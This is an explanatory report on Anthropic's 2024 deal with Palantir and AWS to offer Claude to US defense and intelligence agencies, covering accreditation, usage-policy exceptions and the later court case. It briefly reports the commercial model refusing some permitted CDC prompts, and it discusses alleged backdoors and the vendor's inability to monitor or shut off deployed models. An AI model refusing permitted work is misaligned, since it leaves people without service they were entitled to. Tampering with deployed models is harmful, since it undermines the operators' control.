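# Anthropic's November 2024 partnership with Palantir and AWS for US defense and intelligence: the announcement and its terms

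## What the three companies announced

On 7 November 2024, the AI developer Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Anthropic's Claude models. Palantir issued the press release from Denver, and it included statements from executives of all three companies. Agencies would use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), in a computing environment the Pentagon had accredited for classified data up to the Secret level.

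Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its history in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its later lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they believed that AI would change the world and that someone should build it safely. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh safety and social impact alongside profit. Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023.

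Palantir sells software that combines a customer's scattered data and builds tools on top of it. Government is its larger market, accounting for $408 million of its $726 million revenue (56%) in the third quarter of 2024, according to MarketBeat's *Palantir Technologies Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Palantir's AIP product connects language models to a customer's data and workflows. Fortune (2026) described AIP as dependent on plugging other companies' best models into defense and intelligence work.

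AWS rents out computing power and storage, including in regions it built for the US government. Its parent, Amazon, was also a key investor in Anthropic, as Axios reported on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*.

Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. Palantir supplied the platform and the accredited environment, and AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. Agency analysts would use Claude through Palantir's software.

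### The models, the uses and the start date

The companies promised "the Claude 3 and 3.5 family of models" without specifying which ones. In early November 2024 the phrase could cover six models. Amazon (2024) listed three Claude 3 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A separate notice from Amazon (2024) covered three from the 3.5 generation: Sonnet, an upgraded Sonnet released on 22 October, and Haiku, which became generally available three days before the press release. The differences matter to a buyer. For instance, the upgraded Sonnet had a trial feature for operating a computer directly, but the companies did not say whether that feature would be available on a classified system. Palantir's ordinary customers had fewer models to choose from. Palantir's *Support for Claude 3 Sonnet LLM now available* mentioned Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, but not Opus.

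The release contains five uses for Claude in government:

- processing large amounts of complex data quickly
- drawing insights from data
- finding patterns and trends
- reviewing and preparing documents
- helping officials make better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations, "while preserving their decision-making authorities"

These are office tasks, not specific to an army or a spy service. Some of the wording came from Anthropic's first pitch to government in June 2024, which offered document review and preparation and "data-driven insights" in a list that began with better services for citizens. The headings are broad enough to cover most staff work, from summarizing spare-parts orders to assessing a possible target. The companies neither mentioned targeting nor ruled it out. Reporters could easily read too much into the list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir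 to provide AI models* (2024), for example, misreported the preparation of documents as preparation for operations.

The phrase about decision-making authorities comes closest to a limit on use. On a plain reading, officials keep the legal power to decide and Claude only informs them. But the companies specified no way to enforce this, such as requiring human review or barring the model from certain decisions. An official who is short on time still has full authority, but may simply do what a machine-written summary suggests. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic described its work with national security contractors by repeating four of the five uses almost word for word, and cited this press release in a footnote. It left out the phrase about authorities, perhaps only for brevity.

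The companies also wrote that Claude had become accessible in AIP on AWS "earlier this month", so between 1 and 7 November. This presumably refers to the government environment rather than AIP as a whole, because Sankar's statement in the same release describes a commercial customer that was already using Claude in AIP. Access did not necessarily mean that agencies were using Claude. Five days after the announcement, The Washington Times (2024) still described it as "preparing for work" in the intelligence community. By mid-2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir.

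### What each partner stressed

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the partnership would bring "the next generation of decision advantage" to the agencies' most critical missions, using a military term for deciding faster and better than an opponent. He also promised an "asymmetric AI advantage" to the US government "and its allies". The rest of the release concerns only US agencies and does not mention allies.

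Sankar called Palantir "the first industry partner" to bring Claude to classified environments. Anthropic itself had put two Claude 3 models in AWS's marketplace for the US intelligence community five months earlier, so Palantir was first only in the sense that another company's platform now carried Claude. Palantir had also used the phrase before, in an August 2024 release with Microsoft that quoted Sankar as "thrilled to be the first industry partner" to deploy Microsoft's OpenAI service in classified environments.

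Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, spoke of "responsible AI solutions", better intelligence analysis and efficiency across departments. She did not mention adversaries or an advantage over anyone. The companies also used "responsible" in the body of the release, writing that the partnership "facilitates the responsible application of AI", but they did not explain in either place what made the application responsible.

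In a two-sentence statement, Dave Levy, who ran AWS's worldwide public-sector business, talked about innovation across the public sector and a secure, comprehensive set of cloud services, without mentioning defense or intelligence.

Each executive was describing what their own company sells. Three days earlier, on Palantir's earnings call of 4 November, Sankar had told investors that AI models were "becoming more similar", that the price of running them was falling fast, and that the value lay in the application and workflow layer, which is Palantir's business. Alex Karp, the chief executive, called the language model "the commodity". A company with this view has good reason to offer its customers several models rather than favor one. But Claude may not have been so easy to replace. In March 2026, with Anthropic and the Pentagon in open dispute, Fortune judged the situation "a direct operational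 threat" to Palantir.

### The insurer and its 78 agents

Sankar gave the only performance figure in the release. He said a leading American insurer had automated "a significant portion" of its underwriting, the work of deciding whether to cover a risk and at what price. It used 78 AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out steps of a task, running on AIP and Claude. A process that once took two weeks could now take three hours.

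Cutting two weeks to three hours is a 112-fold speed-up if Sankar meant elapsed time (336 hours), or about 27-fold if he meant ten eight-hour working days (80 hours). He did not specify which.

The earnings call suggests that the figure in the release measures elapsed time. On the call, Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, said that AIP had cut an insurer's "typical underwriting response time" from over two weeks to three hours. Response time includes the days a file spends waiting on somebody's desk. If an underwriter put six hours of work into a file that took two weeks to come back, the applicant would now get an answer 112 times faster, but the agents would have saved at most six hours of labor. The figure in the release is evidence only of faster answers.

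Sankar said on the call that Palantir had automated "the insurance underwriting process", and The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* repeated that claim. The press release said only that a significant portion of the process had been automated. Neither executive mentioned Claude when describing the automation on the call, so the release is the only basis for crediting Claude.

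The more serious gap is that Palantir published the speed of the decisions but no error rate. It gave no comparison with human underwriters and no count of the files that staff had to redo, so a reader of the release cannot tell whether the three-hour decisions are as good as the two-week ones were. Palantir knew that customers might worry about consistent quality. Its *Announcements* (2024), a set of product notes from July, acknowledged this concern and described language models as "inherently non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. In response, Palantir introduced a tool for running AIP workflows against test cases, comparing models and monitoring performance after launch, so AIP customers could measure how often their agents went wrong.

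The insurer's results also may not carry over to intelligence work. An insurer eventually sees bad underwriting in the cost of its claims, but an analyst may never learn that a summary left out a crucial report. Palantir had presented government results on the same earnings call. Sankar said that the company had cut the process of clearing intelligence for release to allies from three days to three hours. Taylor said that the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, let about 20 people match a targeting cell that once had 2,000. Neither of them tied these results to Claude, which had only just reached the government environment, so the insurer was the evidence Palantir had for Claude.

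The company remains anonymous. AIG is an obvious guess, though only a guess, because the following spring Insurance Journal's *AIG* (2025) covered the insurer's use of Anthropic's models in underwriting and claims.

### The missing terms

For an announcement about national security work the release is thin on terms. The companies left out:

- **The price**, whether as a total, a ceiling or a rate.
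- **The duration.** There is a start, earlier that month, and no end or renewal date.
- **The agencies.** "U.S. intelligence and defense agencies" could mean one pilot office or dozens of organizations.
- **Exclusivity.** Later events partly settle this. Within weeks AWS announced that intelligence and defense customers could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Bedrock, Amazon's own service for renting models, in its Top Secret cloud region. Palantir was therefore not the only route to Claude on classified systems.
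- **The model versions**, beyond the two generations.
- **Any limits on use.** The companies mentioned neither Anthropic's Usage Policy, its published rules for customers, nor the exceptions to it that Anthropic had offered to selected agencies since June.

The classification level became less clear when AWS said in a later post about Bedrock that the three-company arrangement handled data up to Top Secret, one level above the Secret environment in the press release.

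The announcement mentions a contract once, in the legal warning about "forward-looking statements" at the end. American companies attach these warnings to their announcements to protect themselves from lawsuits if their predictions fail. Palantir's warning refers to its expectations about "the amount and the terms of the contract" and to the customer's ability to modify or terminate it, but the announcement gives no amount or terms. The same sentence appears word for word in the August release with Microsoft, so it isn't evidence that a particular agency had signed a particular contract that week.

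### The other deals of 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available to agencies through AWS, in the intelligence community's marketplace and in GovCloud, AWS's region for government workloads. The November deal added Palantir's software, which many agencies already used in their work.

Palantir's August arrangement with Microsoft was the closest precedent. It covered GPT-4 and other OpenAI models inside AIP, in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, for work "from logistics, to contracting, to prioritization and action planning". Availability still depended on government authorization and accreditation when that arrangement was announced, whereas Claude was already accessible at the time of the November announcement.

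In October, President Biden signed a national security memorandum meant to speed up the adoption of AI. The Washington Times reported that the chief technology officer of US Central Command spoke that same month of a chatbot her team was running on a secret network. By then, OpenAI had rewritten its rules to permit work with the Pentagon and appointed a former director of the National Security Agency to its board.

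A few days before Anthropic and Palantir's announcement, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was opening its Llama models to US defense and national security users through 14 partners, including AWS and Palantir. This gave Palantir arrangements for three competing families of models in government work within about three months. Clegg was much more concrete about military use than anyone in the Claude release, writing that Scale AI, one of the partners, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities" and that Oracle was using it on aircraft maintenance documents.

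Gizmodo noted that Meta's decision departed from its acceptable use policy. Anthropic had made its equivalent change in June, by contract and for agencies it chose, so it had no new policy to announce in November.

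## What Impact Level 6 covers

The companies left most terms out of the release, but they cited one outside standard, Impact Level 6 (IL6). They wrote that Claude would run in an environment with IL6 accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency. The accreditation lets agencies put Secret documents into that environment, but it is not evidence that Claude reads them well.

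### The four levels

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the harm that a loss of that data could do. DISA defines four levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

| Level | Data | Who may share the infrastructure | Provider's staff with access | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some low-risk nonpublic data | Anyone, including the general public | No nationality restriction | Internet |
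| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as data that directly supports military operations | Other customers, behind strong virtual separation | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal government customers only | Same as level 4 | NIPRNet |
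| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal government customers only, in a closed environment | US citizens | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |

This edition of the guide is dated 30 January 2025, twelve weeks after the announcement. DISA issued an earlier edition in June 2024, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The main IL6 rules probably did not change between the two editions, since Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* cites section numbers from an older edition and gives the same rules on separation and citizenship.

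The requirements increase most between level 5 and level 6. An IL6 provider needs dedicated infrastructure in a building approved for classified work, and its processing, storage and management systems must form a closed environment. Staff with access need at least a Secret clearance. At least five employees must have passed a deeper background investigation so they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

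A provider needs a cleared facility to get an IL6 authorization, and it needs a government contract involving classified work to get the facility cleared. According to DISA, a company therefore cannot get the authorization before it has such a contract. This gave Anthropic a good reason to use an environment that another company had already built.

### Two separate permissions

The "accreditation" in the press release is a provisional authorization from DISA, a finding that a cloud service is secure enough to host Pentagon data at a given level. Before using the service, an agency must issue its own authority to operate, in which one of its officials accepts the risk of putting particular information into a particular system. That official can rely on DISA's security assessment instead of repeating it.

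An IL6 authorization covers a specific service, not a company, so Palantir's description of itself and AWS as "companies to receive" IL6 accreditation was slightly imprecise. AWS got its authorization when it launched its Secret Region, a set of data centers for work classified Secret. Palantir (2022) announced an authorization for its own federal cloud service in October 2022, which made it the third company with an IL6 service, after Microsoft and AWS. Software that runs on another provider's cloud inherits that cloud's security but needs its own assessment, which would explain why Palantir and AWS each hold an authorization.

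Palantir announced its authorization five months before Claude's first release, so DISA's original decision cannot have assessed Claude. DISA has a process for reviewing changes to authorized services and may have reviewed the addition of Claude, but such a review concerns security. DISA grades vulnerabilities by whether they could lead to a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, where integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data. If Claude misread a Secret report and told an analyst that a ship left port in March when it left in May, the analyst would have a wrong answer even though no data had leaked and no security control had failed.

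DISA also did not decide whether a given use of Claude was wise. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) leaves each part of the Pentagon responsible for choosing which data and missions it hands to an outside cloud provider. An agency could test Claude's accuracy before giving its own permission, but DISA's authorization would not include such a test.

### One request, step by step

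In the release, Palantir named the parts of the system but did not explain how they connect, so tracing a request takes some inference. Suppose an analyst has forty Secret reports and wants to know which mention a certain port.

1. The analyst logs in to AIP and types the question. Palantir runs AIP, and the release places it in Palantir's IL6 environment. The analyst presumably connects through SIPRNet and logs in with a hardware token, because DISA requires both at this level.
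2. AIP finds the relevant reports and combines their text with the question. Palantir's software does this too, though how the classified version selects text is not public.
3. AIP passes the combined text to Claude through Amazon SageMaker, which AWS runs. The release documents SageMaker's role. The order of the steps is an inference.
4. Claude writes an answer. Anthropic built the model, but a copy of it must be running inside the closed environment, because Secret text cannot go out to Anthropic's public servers. This is also an inference, though the IL6 rules leave little room for another arrangement. Whether Anthropic could see or stop a particular use is a separate matter.
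5. The answer returns through SageMaker to AIP, and the analyst decides whether to trust it.

In its April 2025 release on another Anthropic deal, Palantir described the third step differently, writing that the IL6 arrangement ran through both SageMaker and Bedrock. Palantir may have added Bedrock after November or left it out of the first announcement. AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a current list of authorized services, includes both at IL6, but it doesn't show which of them were used for Claude in 2024.

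Much of what the analyst sees is Palantir's work. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) estimated, from conversations with people at Palantir, that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customized application. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software and working more like a chatbot than an independent agent. If AIP fails to retrieve the one report that mentions the port, Claude cannot find it, however good the model is.

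Some press coverage, including Çıtak's *Anthropic and Palantir's partnership brings Claude AI to U.S. defense and intelligence* (2024), wrongly reported that the system ran on AWS GovCloud with IL6 accreditation. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, a page for military customers, lists GovCloud authorizations only for levels 2, 4 and 5. The Secret Region is the only AWS region at level 6, so any AWS infrastructure under this arrangement was almost certainly there. The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic had brought Claude to GovCloud in June 2024. Even the Pentagon authorization that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for Claude on GovCloud through Bedrock covered only levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified.

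### The Secret ceiling

The highest classification IL6 covers is Secret. DISA's guide does not apply to missions above that level, for which the intelligence agencies have their own approved cloud services. The November announcement therefore did not by itself allow Claude to be used with Top Secret intelligence, although Palantir addressed it to "intelligence and defense agencies." AWS later said that the three-company arrangement handled Top Secret data, but the IL6 accreditation does not cover such data. Palantir would have needed a separate authorization, or AWS may have confused the arrangement with its own Top Secret service.

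That service is the documented route. AWS made Bedrock generally available in its Top Secret cloud, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 13 January 2025 (AWS News, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret*, 2025). AWS said it would not retain customers' queries or share them with the companies that made the models.

AWS suggested combining Claude with an agency's own databases, but Bedrock's built-in tool for doing so was planned for a later release. Until then, an agency using Bedrock would have had to build that connection itself, whereas AIP came with one.

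By June 2025, Anthropic had models for national security customers, called Claude Gov. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying they could operate in Top Secret environments. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that Claude was available through both Amazon's Top Secret cloud and AIP, but only AIP was in the 2024 announcement.

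### Who was first

Sankar's claim that Palantir was the "first industry partner" to bring Claude to classified environments is true only if AWS's earlier marketplace listing does not count. That same year, Anthropic worked with the Energy Department to have government nuclear specialists test whether Claude would reveal dangerous weapons information. This doesn't contradict Sankar, because the department is not an industry partner, but it shows that the government had already used Claude for sensitive work without Palantir.

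Anthropic made a broader claim in February 2026, when its spokesman told Albergotti that the company was "the first frontier AI company to put our models on classified networks". Frontier AI companies are those that develop the most capable models.

Microsoft has a rival claim, based on its May 2024 deployment of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud cut off from the internet. A Microsoft executive told Manson (2024) that no major language model had operated fully separated from the internet before. But Pentagon officials could use the model only after it was accredited, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use in top secret* (2024), and DefenseScoop later said the May deployment was for testing. According to Microsoft (2025), DISA authorized the company's OpenAI service at IL6 in early February 2025, and the Top Secret authorization came earlier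 that year.

GPT-4 was therefore on a classified cloud about six months before the Palantir announcement, but Claude was available in an IL6 environment about three months before Microsoft's OpenAI service was authorized at that level. Anthropic's claim is fair if it refers to a model that agencies could use for real work, but wrong if it refers to any frontier model on any classified system. Even on the first reading, it holds only for frontier models, because US Central Command was already running a chatbot on a secret network in October 2024.

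Scientific American went further, writing in March 2026 that Anthropic had been "the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's classified hurdles" in late 2024. But DISA had granted that authorization two years earlier, to Palantir's cloud service. The magazine also wrote that Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to operate in that environment. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's authorizations of early 2025, unless no agency had publicly acknowledged using Microsoft's service.

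### The FedStart route

In April 2025 Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. Anthropic aimed to offer Claude at IL5 and at FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the government-wide program for assessing cloud services. Both cover unclassified work, so an analyst could not upload Secret reports there.

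The product also differed. In the November deal, agencies bought Palantir's software with Claude inside it. Through FedStart, they would get Anthropic's own application, Claude for Enterprise, in a compliant environment supplied by Palantir and hosted on Google Cloud. Palantir said Anthropic would start offering the application "in the coming months" to millions of federal employees, including civilian staff with no connection to defense or intelligence, for writing, data analysis and general problem-solving.

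## What the government was allowed to do with Claude

The contract between Anthropic and Palantir is not public, so the evidence of what agencies could do with Claude comes from other documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), issued in a later lawsuit, describes the terms that applied to the Pentagon's suppliers, but it relies on sworn statements by Anthropic executives and does not quote the Palantir contract. The best evidence for November 2024 is Anthropic's general policy, the exceptions it had offered to government since June, and an employee's statement that the Palantir deal followed those exceptions.

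### The rules for ordinary customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024 and still applied when the companies announced their deal. Much of it concerns things like fraud and harassment, but several rules would stop ordinary military or intelligence work. Customers could not use Claude to:

- produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons
- facilitate or promote violence against people or property
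- target or track a person's location or communications without consent, including through "battlefield management applications"
- create and spread deceptive information about a person, group or organization
- identify content for a government to censor
- gain unauthorized access to computer systems
- carry out police work, apart from office tasks and the search for missing people

Anthropic's policy also required human review in some fields. For example, if a company used Claude to help decide whether to insure someone, a qualified professional had to check the result. The policy had no equivalent rule for choosing military targets, presumably because Anthropic did not expect ordinary customers to do that.

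One sentence in the policy allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapted the restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic made that judgment alone and did not promise to publish the results. The clause was still in a 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, so the public rules alone don't establish what a government customer may do.

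### The exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic described its first use of this clause in a June 2024 post, *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, provided the work was lawful. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering secret campaigns of influence or sabotage, and giving early warning of possible military action.

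All other restrictions stayed in place. The post mentions those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's help page on the exceptions listed the same restrictions plus one on domestic surveillance. The post's omission of domestic surveillance probably means little, because Anthropic offered both lists as examples.

Anthropic called the agencies "carefully selected" but did not name them in the post or explain how it chose them. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safeguards to a model's potential for serious harm. The limit excluded none of the models in the Palantir deal, because Anthropic did not release a model under the next level, which requires stricter safeguards, until May 2025.

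None of this mentions Palantir. The most direct link is a comment by an Anthropic employee in an online discussion of the deal. After checking internally, the employee wrote that the partnership was "still subject to the same terms" as the June post. The assurance is secondhand and does not quote the contract, but it is specific, and nothing public from 2024 contradicts it.

One person replied that Anthropic had introduced its exceptions with "for example", so other contracts could have other exceptions. That is a fair point about Anthropic's government business in general, but it is weaker here because the employee was describing the Palantir partnership specifically.

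Anthropic also had to rely on Palantir to apply the restrictions to the agencies. The court said the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy, and Anthropic had no direct agreement with the Pentagon's chief AI office until July 2025. Under Anthropic's standard commercial terms, a customer had to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users followed the policy. If Palantir signed similar terms, it had to try to keep agencies within the rules but did not have to guarantee their compliance.

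### Five cases

Suppose that Anthropic has selected an agency, and that the agency is using Claude through AIP in late 2024 under the June terms.

The government could have Claude summarize intercepted foreign messages. The rule against tracking a person's communications without consent would bar an ordinary customer from doing this, but the exception for foreign intelligence analysis allows it if the work is lawful. The exception covers analysis and does not mention collection. If an analyst asked Claude whose phone to tap next, the agency could call the answer analysis of intelligence it already had, while Anthropic could reasonably call it help with collecting more.

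Warning of a troop build-up is the easiest case because Anthropic named it, writing that such warnings would open "a window for diplomacy" to prevent or deter military action. Diplomacy seems to be a reason for the exception rather than a condition on it, so the agency could send the warning to a general instead of a diplomat without breaking the terms.

The terms probably prohibited using Claude to rank targets for a strike, but the wording is surprisingly loose for such an important use. Anthropic wrote in its June post that its restriction on the "use of weapons" remained, yet the policy's weapons rule covers making and distributing weapons and does not mention using them. The phrase "battlefield management applications" describes target ranking well, but it appears in a rule about tracking people without consent, so it may cover a list of enemy commanders but not a list of bridges. The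 rule against facilitating violence covers both, because it includes violence against property. Anthropic put that rule under a heading about incitement and hateful behavior and probably was not thinking of air forces, but none of the June exceptions exempts them from it.

Anthropic's public terms contain no rule for where foreign intelligence analysis ends and targeting begins. For example, an analyst might ask Claude which of twelve air-defense sites matters most to an enemy's network, which is intelligence analysis the agency may do. An officer could then copy the answer into a list of targets.

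The agency could not have Claude write disinformation, even if it spread the false posts by other means. The policy's main rule here is against creating and disseminating deceptive information, which could be read as applying only when Claude is used for both. But a separate rule bans generating "deceptive or misleading digital content". The agency could still use Claude to uncover somebody else's influence campaign, one of the examples in the June post.

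The terms also barred searching Americans' data in bulk, at least in the obvious cases. The exceptions covered only foreign intelligence, and Anthropic's help page kept the ban on domestic surveillance. But the policy did not define domestic surveillance and had no specific rule about bulk searches. If an agency lawfully held millions of messages sent by foreigners, many of them to Americans, and asked Claude to find every mention of a suspected spy, it would call this foreign intelligence analysis. A civil liberties lawyer might call it a search of Americans' private messages, and the public terms do not settle which is right.

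Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cited a report that law enforcement agencies had "felt stifled" by Anthropic's surveillance rules.

### Claude Gov and the looser terms of 2026

The press release promised the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which Anthropic had trained for the general public, so the models could still refuse requests that analysts were permitted to make. In 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with partners and the government to fix the problem.

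Claude Gov was Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon began using them through partner platforms in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced them. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 complaint that it had built the models on feedback from national security agencies. They were better at handling classified material, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and less likely to refuse work such as threat analysis or support for military operations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic also expected agencies to use them for strategic planning.

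The contractual terms also became looser. The complaint describes a "government-specific addendum" to the Usage Policy and gives one example of what it allowed, the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which matches the June 2024 exceptions. According to the court, by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection".

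These permissions were probably new. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic was planning to let customers like the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, with a human in the loop. A source told Axios that the work until then had been limited to tasks like analyzing cyber threats. If so, the change came about a year after the Palantir announcement, and the 2026 terms don't show what the 2024 deal allowed.

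The public policy moved in a different direction. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* announced a new section on malicious computer and network activity in the version that replaced the June 2024 text in September 2025. Within a few months, Anthropic had spelled out its hacking rules for the public and permitted offensive cyber operations for the Pentagon. The two are compatible, since the government clause exists to allow such differences, but nobody could have learned the Pentagon's terms from the public policy.

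### Whether two limits always applied

In the complaint, Anthropic wrote that its policy had "by its terms" "always prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

The June 2024 policy doesn't mention either use specifically. The words "autonomous" and "warfare" do not appear in it, and "surveillance" appears only in a heading. Anthropic's claim is still reasonably well supported, because broader rules covered both uses. The rules on violence covered weapons that find and kill people by themselves, and the rule against tracking people without their consent also covered mass tracking. A document that appears to be an earlier version of Anthropic's policy also barred businesses from covert tracking and "battlefield management applications", so these limits seem to be older than the government exceptions.

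But "always" obscures how much Anthropic had given up. On the most natural reading of the 2024 terms, an agency could not use Claude to choose targets even if a human made the final decision, whereas the limit in the complaint applies only when there is no human oversight. By early 2026, Anthropic was defending the last two restrictions from what had been a long list.

Anthropic's chief executive made a slightly different claim in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses. This is easier to defend than the complaint's version because a contract can leave out a use without expressly forbidding it.

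The court accepted the stronger claim, listing as an undisputed fact that the Pentagon's version of the policy had contained both prohibitions "at all times". It relied on a declaration from Anthropic, which the government did not contest, and its order does not compare the claim with the wording of the 2024 policy.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, objected in a memo of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law required. He also accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policies.

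Michael's memo also contains the closest thing to a public government interpretation of the contract. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in "warfighting systems", a use he considered "clearly permitted" under the company's contract with a prime contractor. The order does not name the contractor, but it is probably Palantir. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. By early 2026, both sides accepted that the terms allowed Claude in at least some warfighting systems. The June 2024 exceptions do not appear to allow this, unless Claude was only doing intelligence analysis inside those systems.

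### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

Anthropic monitors ordinary customers to enforce its policy, and can slow, suspend or end their access if it finds a violation. It could do none of this on the Pentagon's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy on those systems "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

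Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov included a limited monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block a request or alter the model's behavior.

Anthropic's role ended when it handed a model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The deployed model was static, and Anthropic could not change it or shut it down once it was running. Anthropic could replace it only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested without Anthropic's supervision before approving it.

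The government had at first argued the opposite. Michael warned in his memo of possible "backdoors", and in a declaration of 17 March he wrote that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he submitted another declaration, in which he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. At the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

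The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The judge treated this as "conceding that this risk was entirely unfounded", though the order records no direct admission that there was no backdoor. The government still made a narrower argument, that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it. The judge answered that the Pentagon tested each model and decided when to deploy it.

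These findings concern the Pentagon's systems in general, and much of the detail is about Claude Gov, which came after the Palantir announcement. They very probably apply to November 2024 as well, because Palantir's environment was closed by design and Anthropic would have had even less opportunity to monitor a model that another company was running inside it.

Anthropic had to rely on its contractual rights. Its standard commercial terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance, and its 2025 terms for a federal reseller let it ask customers to verify how they were using Claude. Whether Palantir accepted such a clause is unknown. Even if it did, Palantir could not freely hand over Secret prompts, and Anthropic would first need a reason to ask. The person who had questioned the words "for example" in the online discussion also suggested having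 a few Anthropic employees review how agencies were using the models. Anthropic later obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects, but the court still found that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

If Anthropic learned of a violation, it could complain to Palantir, end the contract or withhold the next model, but the old model would keep running until someone else removed it. The model's own training was the only restraint that worked without anyone's cooperation. In this respect the 2024 deal may have been stricter than what followed, because Anthropic trained Claude 3 and 3.5 to refuse a range of requests from the public and later gave the Pentagon models that refused less.

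## The case for the deal, the case against it, and the evidence since

In November 2024, supporters and critics of the deal mostly argued from predictions, because Claude had barely reached the agencies. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested several of those predictions.

### The arguments in 2024

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal in an online post that he said he had shown to Anthropic first but that gave his own views. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government because it is such an important actor, and that trying to keep it from using AI is not a viable strategy. He considered intelligence analysis "definitely fine" but said a company should think very carefully before crossing some other lines. He also worried that people would expect AI safety to solve every problem at once, and so require a company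 to rule out all government misuse of its models before it could work on preventing catastrophes.

One participant in the discussion argued that if the companies refused, the government would build its own language models, probably on the National Security Agency's computers. Another participant thought that Anthropic would gain useful experience running models in highly secure environments. A frequent critic of the company also agreed with Hubinger, since he did not expect catastrophic risk to come from military technology or intelligence analysis. But he feared that defense work would cloud Anthropic's judgment and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account.

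One supporter of the deal thought it might still be possible to shut the government out, because slow procurement and exclusive contracts with older suppliers could delay military AI by two years or more. That might have worked if every leading developer had refused, but Palantir already had arrangements for OpenAI's and Meta's models, so Anthropic could not have kept the agencies away from AI by itself. This supports Hubinger's argument but also raises the standard it must meet, because if the government was going to get a good model anyway, any good from the deal had to come from changing how the government used AI.

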